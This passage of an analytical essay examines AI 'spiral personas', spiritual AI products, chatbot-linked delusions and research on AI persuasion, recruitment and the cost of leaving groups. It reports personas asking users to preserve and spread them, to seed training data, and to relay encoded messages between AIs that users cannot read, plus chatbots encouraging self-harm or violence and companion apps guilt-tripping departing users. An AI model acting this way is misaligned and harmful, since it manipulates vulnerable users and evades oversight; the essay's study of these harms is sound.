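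In May, the user introduced the persona on forums about AI sentience, usually with a few words of their own above a long manifesto the AI wrote. The user posted less about their earlier interests, and soon the AI was writing most of the account's comments too. Users called these pairs of a user and an AI dyads, and many of the relationships became romantic.

The projects came in June. Personas asked users to do some or all of the following:

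- spread short texts that would call up similar personas in other people's chatbots
- save a description of the persona, so that the user could restore it later or move it to another company's model
- found a forum, a chat server or a website
- publish treatises on spirals and consciousness, often with the stated aim of getting them into the training data of future models
- campaign for AI rights.

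Lopez is most comfortable with the last of these because it is mostly open and often matches something the user already believed. She also found that the personas that campaigned for rights were more honest on average.

By July, some users had stopped writing their own posts and only passed on the AI's words. They posted so often that moderators of ordinary forums removed their posts. The removals hardly discouraged them and led to new forums for AI-written material. There, two personas could hold a long conversation while their users copied the messages back and forth. In one case the messages switched to an encoding that people can't read unaided, so the users presumably no longer knew what they were posting. Lopez decoded some of these messages and found commitments to non-violence, among other things.

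The activity declined in August, probably because OpenAI retired GPT-4o that month. Some users had stopped earlier, most often because the persona told them a lie they couldn't believe.

### Preaching to an empty room

People spent many evenings on these projects, often with little result. Brinsa (2026), in *A Religion With No Church*, retells an August 2026 follow-up report by The Verge, a technology news site, and says that many of the accounts drew little or no engagement. Some believers seemed to be writing more for future training data than for human readers.

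TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026), another summary of the report, gives Lopez's rough estimate of 10,000 cases at one point in 2025, spread over five platforms. It also cites CivAI, an organisation that tracked such personas and found that about 30% later organised some kind of project. Lopez had called projects "a very consistent development".

The difference may come from where Lopez looked. Suppose 1,000 people had spiral personas and 100 of them posted about it. Someone searching Reddit would find only those 100, and could easily conclude that these personas nearly always get people to post. The demands were therefore probably less typical of spiral personas than her account suggests, and there may have been many more users who didn't post than anyone has counted.

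It is also doubtful whether the people who did post formed a community. Gizmodo describes people gathering on Reddit and the chat service Discord around shared symbols, above all the spiral. But Lopez couldn't tell how far they shared an ideology rather than a set of themes that their chatbots kept producing. Some users were upset to find other people posting what they took for private insights, and assumed that someone had leaked or stolen them, whereas members of a congregation would expect each other to hold the same beliefs.

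### Good Samaritans or hosts

Lopez calls the harmful personas parasites. A commenter on her essay, nostalgebraist, objected that she had described the texts closely but said very little about what users believed. Someone who thinks a persona is a conscious being in trouble is acting charitably by posting strange manifestos on its behalf. This may well be misguided, but it is voluntary, unlike hosting a parasite. nostalgebraist argued that describing Christianity the same way would mean describing a text that infects people and makes them put up large buildings, without mentioning that Christians believe it.

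Another commenter replied that personas that claim to be conscious and ask for help will be copied more than personas that don't, so they will become more common even if every claim is false. nostalgebraist accepted that this was plausible, but only because of how people respond to such claims, which Lopez had left out.

Lopez answered that a host's good intentions don't make something less of a parasite, since an ant infected with a mind-altering fungus might also feel wonderful and want to share the feeling. She also thought that users acted partly out of self-importance, which the AI had "seeded and reinforced". Other commenters suspected that it had only reinforced what was already there. Lopez had tried to write that most cases were harmless but found that she couldn't honestly do so. However, she withheld most details of what individual users believed, partly to protect them from hostile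 attention, which makes her judgement hard to check.

The two explanations are compatible, because charity and self-importance explain why a particular user agrees to a request, while copying explains why that request is so common.

Users' beliefs also tie the benefits they get from a persona to what it asks of them. Lopez reports that many users felt hopeful and energetic because they thought a new era was beginning and that they were among the first to know. A user who declines to spread the message can still talk to the persona, but is unlikely to keep feeling chosen to spread it. Similarly, spiral personas often used the word "ache" for having no existence beyond the end of a chat, and a user who takes this literally will see refusing to preserve the persona as letting a friend die.

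### Would a private persona be kinder?

If these patterns behave like parasites, biology should help predict which ones do the most harm. In *Persona Parasitology*, Raymond Douglas tries to work this out, and three parasitologists who read the essay found it broadly sensible. Douglas argues that the parasite is the pattern of information that passes between people and models, and that the persona is closer to a symptom. A persona could therefore be sincerely kind while belonging to a pattern that spreads by exploiting people.

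Parasites that need long, close contact with a host tend to become milder, because a dead host passes nothing on. Those that can survive outside the host, or be carried by another animal, can do more damage and still spread. The same might apply to personas. In an invented example, a mild persona leaves its user well enough to continue for two years and prompts one public post a week. A harsh one has its user posting 50 times a day, but after two months the user breaks down and stops.

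| | Mild persona | Harsh persona |
|---|---|---|
| Months of use | 24 | 2 |
| Public posts in that time | 104 | 3,000 |
| New users if it spreads through friends (one for every ten months of use) | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| New users if it spreads through posts (one for every 1,000 posts) | 0.1 | 3 |

A pattern grows only if each user brings in more than one other. The mild persona spreads and the harsh one dies out when users recruit through friends, but the reverse happens when they recruit through posts. Douglas adds that a visibly unwell person is unlikely to draw others in, although a dramatic breakdown can attract attention. Patterns that spread through training data could do even more harm, since the user only has to upload the manifesto once. If AI systems pass a pattern directly to one another, harming people does not make it less likely to spread.

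Douglas warns that even a "milder" private persona could evolve to take as much of a user's devotion as possible while leaving him just able to function. The argument also applies only to patterns that spread. A persona that one man has built up over a year of private conversation and never mentions to anyone is under no pressure to be mild.

Douglas named late 2026 as the time to check the main prediction, that distinct strains would appear, each suited to a particular route and kind of person. It would count against strong selection if the phenomenon still looked uniform, or if the same personas used several routes at once. The dyads Lopez described already combined routes by founding forums, spreading prompts and writing for training data. Press coverage from August 2026 describes much the same mixture of consciousness, AI rights and spirals as she did a year earlier, but this is weak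 evidence because much of that coverage looks back at 2025.

A second prediction was that habits such as seeking to be preserved would last, while arbitrary imagery would drift. The spirals have lasted longer than this suggests, though Douglas allowed that they might serve some purpose. New imagery did appear on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026 and gained 1.5 million registered accounts within four days. *Prophet bots* (Hyde, 2026) describes Crustafarianism, a religion that the agents there seem to have created, which uses lobsters instead of spirals. It could be an early example of a pattern passing between AI systems, but nothing connects it to the spiral personas, so it isn't good evidence of a new strain.

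Douglas also expected that if AI companies suppressed these personas, subtler ones would replace them within months. TechRepublic reports that posts fell sharply after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o for good in February 2026. About half the accounts Lopez had recorded were still active and devoted to the subject, and newer models could still produce similar behaviour under some conditions. These facts fit a simpler explanation, that one model was unusually prone to the pattern and its users carried on as best they could without it, so they don't show that the personas have adapted.

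An experiment by Lopez supports the simpler account. She got spiral-like behaviour out of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model whose training data ended in August 2024, before the spiral posts existed, so the model can't have learned the behaviour from them. A prompt may therefore mostly trigger something that many models can already do, in which case it passes on very little that selection could act on. Douglas did say that strains would take longer to appear if the phenomenon stayed small, as it has, but the theory has so far predicted little that was later observed.

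### Awakening by subscription

Most new kinds of AI persona in 2026 were commercial products designed by people. *Spiralware* surveys dozens of products, and Pollak, its author, uses the title word for AI that someone has deliberately set up, or built a ritual around, to transform its users spiritually. These products typically include a named guide, a store of spiritual writings, a long memory presented as the user's journey, and daily practices. Some apps speak as a famous guru and others as the user's own "higher self". Pollak worries more about the second kind, because people can dismiss a guru's advice as someone else's opinion.

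The products call for money, regular attention and personal information. One app ranks users from Seeker up to Awakened. Another stores users' journals and dreams in a memory that lasts from session to session, so they would lose that history by switching. A third is marketed to people struggling with addiction or money troubles as costing less than a therapy session. According to an archived version of Starseed Oracle's website, contradictory answers were proof that the product was working, since the user might have changed in the meantime. Users who believed that explanation could never catch the product in a lie, and catching an AI in a lie is how many of Lopez's users had got out.

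By contrast, Ask The Goddess, an app with 72 goddesses to consult, tells users that its answers are symbolic and not predictions. Pollak doesn't think all these products are harmful, and suspects that some of their makers have thought harder about the risks than their critics have. He says he inferred nearly everything from product pages, clinical anecdotes and a little press coverage, so the survey can show what companies offer but not how the products affect users.

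The best-documented example is the Architect. In early 2025 Robert Edward Grant, an entrepreneur and mystic with about 700,000 Instagram followers, announced an AI trained on his writings about sacred geometry and ancient civilisations. It told users about their past lives, and some believed it was a higher intelligence that had chosen Grant as its channel. Anyone with a ChatGPT account could use it for free. Grant later moved it to his own messaging platform, and it is now a premium feature of Gaia, a streaming service for spiritual programmes.

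Followers of the Architect also go on pilgrimages. In May 2026 Grant led a paying group around Britain, with private morning access to Stonehenge and a visit to Glastonbury Tor. Videos of such gatherings show people standing in a circle among the stones while one of them holds up a phone and the AI gives instructions for a ritual. Grant plans a trip to Egypt for next year's eclipse.

Members of this group travel and chant together, so some of the benefit must come from one another's company. But Grant had an audience before he had an AI, so this looks more like a human-led group that uses the Architect than a following that the persona gathered. The known demands are fees, as the ten-hour model would predict for a commercial persona. Pollak's account doesn't suggest that followers have to cut off relatives or give up medicine, and an expensive holiday at Stonehenge is a harmful commitment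 only if someone can't afford it.

Money can also become involved earlier. Religion Watch's *Self-generated spirituality by AI?* (2025) describes a belief system that grew out of experiments with language models and had devotees and a traded crypto token by January 2025. Token holders stood to gain if more believers bought the token.

### Nineteen people who came to harm

The worst documented outcomes come from private conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from the chat records of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, or whose families did. The researchers defined 28 codes for user and chatbot behaviors, had a language model apply them, and checked a sample of 560 messages themselves. Its labels matched theirs moderately well.

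In 37.5% of its messages, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation, and in 21.2% it presented itself as sentient. Nine of the records involved new pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel. Some users devised elaborate rituals to carry "their" chatbot from one conversation to the next, much as the spiral dyads did. One user tried to found a church, and another died by suicide while messaging with the chatbot.

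Conversations tended to continue more than twice as long after messages in which either side expressed romantic interest as after other messages. This doesn't show that romance kept people talking, since people already absorbed in a conversation are more likely to declare love.

The chatbots come closest to demanding something harmful when they respond to crises. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%. After the 82 messages about violence towards others, they encouraged the user in a third of cases according to one part of the paper, and in 17% according to another. The lower figure may be a mistake, since 17% is also the share in which they discouraged violence. In one exchange, a user wanted to kill employees of an AI company for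 destroying his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to bring her back first, and endorsed revenge if he still wanted it afterwards.

These percentages don't measure how often chatbots harm people. Many participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, journalists referred others, and the researchers excluded records with no sign of delusion. A few people with tens of thousands of messages can also dominate the totals. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people with similar histories for *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, but the two teams share members and probably participants, so the interviews add little independent evidence.

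The study is also less informative about demands than its size suggests. None of its 28 codes covers requests to give money, recruit others or cut off friends. The closest is a code for claims that the chatbot understands the user in a way nobody else does. A person could easily take such a claim as a reason to see less of other people, though it isn't a request.

### Who gets what

Shipley (2026), a scholar of new religious movements, asks in *The Guru in Your Pocket* whether AI could be the beginning of a new kind of religious movement. Most of these cases have some features of such a movement.

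| Case | Benefit | Demand | Who gains | Real group? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral dyads | Companionship, hope, a mission | Posting, preserving the persona, campaigning | Nobody obvious, though the pattern spreads | Some loose forums, many users alone |
| Spiralware apps | Guidance, a sense of progress | Fees, personal data, daily use | Developers | Sometimes a chat server or retreat |
| The Architect | Revelation, fellow pilgrims | Subscription and travel fees | Grant and Gaia | Yes, mostly Grant's own followers |
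| The 19 harmed users | Admiration, affection, a sense of discovery | Mostly time, with some encouragement of self-harm or violence | Nobody obvious | Not during the conversations |
| r/MyBoyfriendIsAI | Recognition, practical help | Mild forum rules | Members | Yes |

The groups whose members clearly do something for one another make the mildest demands or just charge money, and the most serious harm came to people who were alone with a chatbot. These cases don't establish that groups protect people, because the 19 users were in the study because they had been harmed, and nobody has looked as hard for harmed followers of the Architect. Other people did help some of the 19 afterwards. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) describes the kind of support group through which the researchers found many of the 19.

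No case in the table has a proven penalty for refusing. As far as anyone has documented, a user who declined a spiral persona's request to start a forum could keep talking to it as before, whereas Yisroel's community could expel his children from school if he refused its contract. By a strict definition, the cases in the table are requests that accompany a benefit. They become bundles only where the user's own beliefs tie the benefit to the request, as with belief in the mission or the fear of letting a friend die.

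Researchers could check this in chat records by finding the moments when a user refused something and seeing whether the chatbot's next messages were colder, repeated the request or dropped it. Moore and colleagues, who have published their annotation tool, could add a 29th code for refusals and apply it to the messages they already have.

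## How people are recruited

Demanding groups usually grow slowly, and mostly through people who already know a member. *Becoming a World-Saver* (Lofland and Stark, 1965), the best-known study of this and one of the smallest, describes the American beginnings of the Unification Church under a disguised name. The church was a Korean movement whose members outsiders later called Moonies, and its founder taught that God would restore the world to the state of the Garden of Eden by 1967. Its missionary, "Miss Lee", arrived in a university town in the Pacific Northwest in 1959 and won five fully committed converts in two years. The group then moved to a West Coast city, and by the end of 1964 it had more than 150 adherents.

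### Friends before beliefs

Lofland and Stark describe conversion as a funnel of seven conditions, each of which narrows the pool of possible converts. The future converts had long felt badly frustrated, tended to see their problems in religious terms, and were already looking for a religion that would make sense of them. They met the group at a turning point, such as a move to a strange town or a failed exam, and grew fond of a member. They had few close ties to outsiders, or those ties stopped influencing them. Only people who went on to work for the cause met the last condition, intensive contact with other members. Four others, whom Lofland and Stark call verbal converts, professed a belief that members accepted as sincere but did nothing for the group.

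Converts formed friendships in the group before they accepted its beliefs. Miss Lee's first convert was Bertha, a young mother who had recently moved to the area. Several of the other early converts were people Bertha knew or could reach through friends: two neighbours, one neighbour's husband, and a man who worked with him. A graduate student called Lester turned his life over to Miss Lee weeks before he settled his doubts about her doctrine. Lofland and Stark wrote that "final conversion was coming to accept the opinions of one's friends".

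They had complete information on only 15 converts, all of whom fitted the model. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because conditions like frustration also fit many people who never join anything. Breschel notes in an encyclopedia entry that Lofland later maintained that the model was only an example of how to describe conversion to one movement.

The part about friendship has held up best. In *Networks and Religion*, Everton reviews decades of later research, including a 1980 article in which Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge found that people were much more likely to become Mormons if they had first made friends with Mormons. Ordinary members, not missionaries, did most of this work, according to *Networks and Religion Ties That Bind* (2014), and Mormon guidance was to play down religion while the friendship was forming. Marc Sageman, who studied the global jihadist movement, found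 that 83% of its members had joined through some kind of social tie.

A figure like 83% needs a comparison. If nearly everyone in a neighbourhood knows a militant, most recruits will know one too, whether or not the acquaintance had any influence. Most people who know a member never join. Stark and Bainbridge's data on a doomsday group are more informative because they cover members both with and without family ties to the group, though they concern leaving rather than joining. Only 14% of the leaders' close relatives quit, compared with two-thirds of the members who had no relatives in the group.

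Everton mentions one clear exception, the Hare Krishnas, who had to recruit strangers because the group required members to cut all outside ties. A group that isolates its members therefore gains fewer recruits. Users of spiral personas had a similar disadvantage because they mostly posted to strangers.

### The guests who went home

Many parents of young converts in the 1970s thought friendship couldn't explain such a sudden change. Some psychologists agreed and said groups like the Unification Church "brainwashed" converts, using isolation, exhaustion and constant group pressure to override their ability to choose. The idea came from research on political re-education in China. The psychiatrist Robert Lifton's influential account of that re-education was based on interviews with 40 people and had no comparison group.

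Eileen Barker, a sociologist in Britain, and Marc Galanter, a psychiatrist in the United States, tested the idea by following guests through the church's workshops. Both found that the numbers fell at every stage. Most guests went home without joining, even though they had been curious enough to accept an invitation. Barker also found that many of those who joined left within a few years, without anyone having to rescue them.

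If recruiters had a technique that could override anyone's will, most of the guests should have stayed. The American Psychological Association declined to endorse brainwashing as an explanation of new religious movements because it found the research too weak. Snow and Machalek (1983) saw little scientific basis for the popular belief that people could recognise brainwashed converts by their eyes, and warned that such beliefs had often been used to justify persecution.

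Some defenders of the coercion view reply that recruiters sometimes hid which group they belonged to, so guests couldn't make an informed choice, however few of them stayed. This is a fair complaint, but deceiving people is different from taking away their ability to decide. The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki, another defender, argued that brainwashing explains why members find it so hard to leave, not why they join. If he is right, low recruitment rates don't count against the brainwashing theory, but the many departures Barker recorded still do.

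The third reply is that a method can overwhelm a few people and be harmless to everyone else. Low joining rates rule out a technique that works on almost anyone, but they don't show that everyone could resist it. If 5% of a workshop's guests join, each guest may have had a one-in-twenty chance of joining, or the workshop may have recruited every member of a vulnerable 5% and nobody else. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to predict who was vulnerable before the workshop and see whether those people joined.

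### What an AI could take over

An AI can easily make the first contact because it can talk to many people at once. But most chatbots have to wait for the user to start the conversation, and operators who send unsolicited messages run into spam filters and identity checks.

An AI could also supply the friendship that precedes belief. Many users already consider an AI a friend, and Lester's attachment to Miss Lee shows how much doubt a person can set aside for someone he likes. But a human friend who has given up a career for a doctrine is also some evidence that a sensible person can believe it. A persona doesn't provide this evidence because it has given up nothing. Everton adds that people conform partly for fear of losing relationships. A newcomer with five friends in a group risks losing all of them if he argues, while most personas will keep chatting with someone who disagrees. It is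 hard to say how much these differences matter, because *Ideology and Recruitment in Religious Groups* (1984) points out that researchers have long known that ties bring people in but have been less sure what kind of tie is needed.

Introducing someone to other members is the hardest part of recruitment to automate. A chatbot can tell a user about a group and when it meets, but a person has to be at the meeting, remember the newcomer's name and give them a lift home.

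In a dyad, this last step disappears. The user first meets and then befriends the same persona, and anyone who talks to it for hours each night already has the intensive contact that turned verbal converts into active ones.

### Fourteen minutes with an expert

The newest experiments on AI persuasion test whether a conversation can change an opinion or prompt a small act, which is a narrower question than whether it can recruit someone. AI does this very well. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paired 6,923 people with either an AI or a human persuader in text conversations. In three of their four experiments the subject was British policy, and the conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. People rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The table shows the change relative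 to people who chatted about something unpolitical.

| Human persuader | Change in agreement (points) | How much further AI moved people (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters coached on the AI's methods | 9.7 | 4.1 |

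The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the topics, been paid to research them for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can deliver. It answered almost immediately with about 300 words, whereas a debater took a minute and a half to write about 50. When the researchers limited the AI to a debater's speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. People also couldn't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both kinds were associated with about the same amount of persuasion. This is useful to a leader with a false doctrine, although similar dialogues can weaken false beliefs.

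In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

Most of these effects wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect on policy opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months. The human persuaders were strangers, so they lacked the advantage that Mormon neighbours had.

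### Eight weeks of hints

Unlike paid participants, who have to sit through the conversation, ordinary users can talk about whatever they like. To see how much this matters, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot and had registered voters in three American states use it for four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of the voters to three groups for eight more weeks. In one group, the chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used an unaltered chatbot, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

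Eight weeks of hints moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the hints shifted answers by about 1 percentage point and the conversation by about 21.

The chatbot brought up basic income in only 3.4% of its conversations with the people it was meant to persuade, and 40% of those people never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create openings. The rarity of the hints doesn't fully explain the small effect, because Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of only 0.068 even among people who heard an argument because of the hidden instruction. The hints were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People in this group were also slightly more likely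 to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

The real difference is probably somewhat less than tenfold. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation within minutes, but many people had last come across a hint days or weeks earlier. The September follow-up to the debating experiments showed that opinions formed in an open conversation fade too.

This is good evidence that a company couldn't easily use an ordinary assistant to promote a cause covertly. It is much weaker evidence about an app that people download to consult a guru, where every conversation is a chance to bring up the cause and nobody has to hide it.

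### Agreeing, acting and joining

Someone can move a slider from 50 to 63 without giving anything up. In the ten-hour example, joining a strict group would take all of Anna's time, so an argument for its doctrine won't make her join unless belonging is also worth more to her than the life she has. Lofland and Stark's verbal converts accepted the whole message without giving up an evening for it. Snow and Machalek point out that members of the same movement differ greatly in commitment, so even formal membership can mean very little.

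Small acts don't reliably follow from opinions either. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which AI models asked a total of 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. But the versions of the AI that changed the most opinions did not collect the most signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their minds and the worst of eight ways to get them to sign. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who had.

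An AI recruiter would therefore probably be better at getting sympathetic people to take a first step than at persuading sceptics, which fits the old finding that converts were already seekers. But giving a signature or a few pence is a much smaller commitment than ending a marriage or working unpaid for a year, and nobody has run experiments on those larger commitments, for ethical reasons.

Small average effects also shouldn't be too reassuring, because recruitment depends on the few people who change a great deal. If 500 million people were using chatbots in 2025, Lopez's rough estimate of 10,000 spiral-persona cases comes to one user in 50,000. An experiment with 3,160 people would probably include none of them, so it could find an average effect close to zero and miss everyone who was enormously affected.

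### Ten chatbots and two pretend extremists

Researchers can study rare cases by posing as vulnerable users. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, did this in *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026). Two analysts talked separately to ten AI systems about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. For each subject they played someone who was curious, someone who already held extreme views and someone who wanted to act on them. They started from the same prompts, then improvised, and ended each conversation after ten prompts. They scored all 1,800 responses from 1 (no risk) to 5 (critical).

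| System | Type | Average risk | Responses scoring 4 or more, out of 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arya | Fringe | 4.2 | 162 |
| Nomi | Companion | 2.2 | 22 |
| Replika | Companion | 2.2 | 6 |
| Gemini | General | 1.9 | 14 |
| Meta AI | General | 1.8 | 3 |
| Character.AI | Companion | 1.6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | General | 1.4 | 2 |
| ChatGPT | General | 1.4 | 0 |
| Grok | General | 1.3 | 2 |
| Claude | General | 1.1 | 0 |

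Arya, a chatbot that belongs to Gab, a social network with a large far-right following, often added conspiracy theories that the analyst hadn't mentioned, though even Arya argued against violence. It differed so much from the other chatbots that the scoring details hardly matter. A company can evidently get a chatbot to promote an ideology if it wants to.

The gap between companions and general chatbots is less certain. Companions averaged 2.0 and general chatbots 1.5, but there were only three companions, and one of them did better than Gemini and Meta AI. The analysts had also set up the companions as friends who were "edgy", free of judgement and unafraid to speak the truth. A general chatbot with the same instructions might have scored worse. More worryingly, Nomi's average score rose by 1.5 points between the first response and the tenth, and in some conversations it rejected an extremist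 claim at first but had adopted it by the end.

Dukić and colleagues counted a response as "recruitment" if it pointed the user to a fringe or extremist group or encouraged him to start one. Arya did this 45 times. The nine mainstream systems did it nine times in 1,620 responses, and eight of those times were in conversations about misogyny. These responses barely count as introductions, because the user would still have to find the group and get on with its members.

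Pretend users can reveal how a product will respond to a given kind of person before a real one comes to harm, but not how many real users start such conversations or whether anyone believes the answers. The analysts had instructions to press harder where a system showed weakness, which a real user might not do. Ten prompts are also very few compared with the months that some of the 19 people in the delusion study spent with their chatbots, so the test may understate what happens in long relationships. Dukić and colleagues accept that there is little data on how such conversations relate to people's later actions.

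### Where the funnel is narrowest

In an invented example, a million people use a persona that promotes a group. The persona mentions the group to 20,000 of them, 1,000 come to like the idea, and 20 become lasting members. Doubling any one of the three rates would double the number of members, so the limiting step is the one whose rate is hardest to raise.

Better persuasion can increase recruitment only so much. AI moved opinions nearly three times as far as an ordinary member of the public, but only about one and a half times as far as a skilled debater, and a group's best recruiters are presumably skilled already. Greater reach could increase recruitment far more, since the persona could mention the group to every user. Velez and colleagues' results suggest that this would annoy users, but an operator who cared most about winning converts might accept losing some customers.

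The last step has a different limit, which is how many newcomers the members can befriend. If a group has ten members who can each befriend two newcomers a year, it will gain 20 people a year whether the AI sends it 1,000 candidates or 10,000. This is probably the main limit on a human-led group's growth, and AI will help such a group mainly by finding likely candidates and freeing members from other work. The limit is higher for a following that meets online, where newcomers can welcome one another, as they can on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI.

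A dyad has no such ceiling. Forming one does not seem to take much persuasion either, since many of the relationships described on that forum began by accident. The number of harmful dyads should depend mostly on how many susceptible people use a product that makes harmful requests. The limiting step is therefore reaching enough people, which the largest AI companies already do.

Researchers could test how much human ties matter in recruitment with a harmless group, such as a charity that needs volunteers. They would randomly assign people who enquire about the charity to a week of conversations with a chatbot, a week of contact with a volunteer, or both, and count how many in each condition still turn up six months later. If the chatbot did as well as the volunteer, human ties would matter less than sixty years of field studies suggest, and human-led groups could grow much larger than ten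 busy members could make them.

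## What it costs to leave

The friends who draw someone into a demanding group are often the first people she loses when she leaves it. She may also forfeit property, find that employers don't want her skills, or no longer know who she is. The group may punish her. She may be unwilling to leave unless other members do too, while they wait for her to leave. AI companions create some of these obstacles much more than others.

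### Wealth that members can't take with them

The traditional Israeli kibbutz gave an engineer and a cook the same standard of living, so the engineer had good reason to leave. In *The Limits of Equality* (2008), the economist Ran Abramitzky found that many productive members stayed partly because the kibbutz owned its houses and factories in common, and a member who left could not sell her share.

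In an invented example, every member draws an income of 60 and gets another 50 from the shared property, for a total of 110. Noa, an engineer, could earn 100 outside, so she stays. If a financial crisis cuts what each member gets from the property to 30, her total falls to 90 and she leaves. The cook, who could earn 50 outside, stays in both cases.

Abramitzky followed individuals from Israel's 1983 census to its 1995 census and found that the most productive kibbutz members were the most likely to leave. He then compared kibbutzim after a financial crisis in the late 1980s hit some much harder than others. Richer kibbutzim lost fewer members and stayed closer to equal pay. This is unusually good evidence because the crisis changed how much members would lose by leaving, and they hadn't chosen that change. However, a badly managed kibbutz may have lost its members' confidence along with its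 money. Equal pay isn't a harmful commitment, but shared wealth could hold people to one in the same way.

### Losing people and losing a self

Some friendships fade when a person stops coming to services, but shunning ends them all at once and shows the remaining members what would happen to them if they left.

Rosie Luther interviewed ten former Jehovah's Witnesses, aged 20 to 44, for *What Happens to Those Who Exit Jehovah's Witnesses* (2023). They described lasting damage to their mental health, job prospects and satisfaction with life. Many felt lonely or worthless, and some stayed suspicious of other people for years because members of their former community had informed on one another. Ten interviews can't show how common these effects are, and someone who left quietly and did well has less reason to volunteer.

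People who leave a group can lose their sense of who they are, even if they keep their families. The sociologist Helen Rose Fuchs Ebaugh, a former nun, interviewed 185 people who had given up a role that once defined them, including former doctors, other former nuns and divorced people. In *Becoming an Ex* (1988), she describes a stage at which many of them felt they belonged nowhere. The change was easier for those who had already found new work or friends. Most of them had left roles not usually considered harmful, so feeling lost after leaving a group is poor evidence that the group mistreated someone.

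### Waiting for everyone else

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues measured the trap in which each person stays because the others do. They asked American college students, with real money at stake, how much they would want to be paid to give up a social media app for four weeks. If other students kept using it, the average student wanted $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram. But students would have paid an average of $28 and $10, respectively, to have everyone leave, including themselves.

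Much of the difficulty of leaving therefore came from being the only one to go. A congregation could be trapped in the same way if many members had privately stopped believing but each stayed for fear of losing the others. Yisroel had friends who also led double lives, and they might have found it easier to leave together. Leaving together wouldn't have helped him much with his marriage or his children's school places, though, and losing either would be much harder than giving up an app for a month.

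### Did leaving do the damage?

In *High-cost Religion, Religious Switching, and Health* (2010), Christopher Scheitle and Amy Adamczyk analyzed some 30,000 responses to the General Social Survey from 1972 to 2006. Among people raised in strict groups, such as the Mormons or Jehovah's Witnesses, about 40% of those who stayed said their health was excellent, compared with about 25% of those who switched to another religion and about 20% of those who gave up religion.

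Some former Mormons may have become ill before they left, rather than because they left. Someone too depressed to attend may drift away, and a quarrel at home can damage both a person's health and her standing in the congregation. People in the survey reported their health only once, so the data can't show whether illness came before or after leaving. Leaving may also affect health without any grief or shunning, for example if a former Mormon takes up smoking.

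Scheitle and Adamczyk also found that people who had left strict groups reported worse health than people who had left other religions. This counts against the idea that leavers in general are just troubled people. But the difficulty of leaving complicates even this comparison. Suppose a member loses 2 units of well-being by leaving a mild church and 20 by leaving a strict one. People will leave the mild church over a dull preacher, but they will leave the strict one only when life inside has become at least 20 units worse than life outside. The strict group's leavers would then have been worse off than the mild church's leavers even before they left, and leaving might still have greatly improved their lives.

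Choosing who leaves at random is the cleanest way to separate the effects of leaving from the state people were already in. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a random group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Their wellbeing rose slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations. Nobody could run the same experiment with Jehovah's Witnesses. Companies that offer AI companions have come close by accident, because they sometimes withdraw a companion from all its users on the same day, whatever state those users are in.

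### When a companion answers a goodbye

Users can meet resistance even when closing an app for the night. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Across three sets of real conversations, 12% to 23% contained a farewell. The share was above half in some groups of the longest conversations, so an app that reacts to goodbyes will mostly reach its most engaged users.

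The researchers then had a language model play the user on six companion apps, chat for four exchanges and say goodbye, 200 times on each app. Two of them judged whether the app's reply to the goodbye put emotional pressure on the user to stay. It did in 59% of cases on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai, or 37.4% across these five apps. (The paper's abstract gives 43%, which doesn't match these counts.) The most common tactic was to protest that the user was leaving too soon. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never used any of these tactics, so a companion app can evidently work without them.

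In an experiment, 1,161 American adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time (seconds) | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
| It has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |
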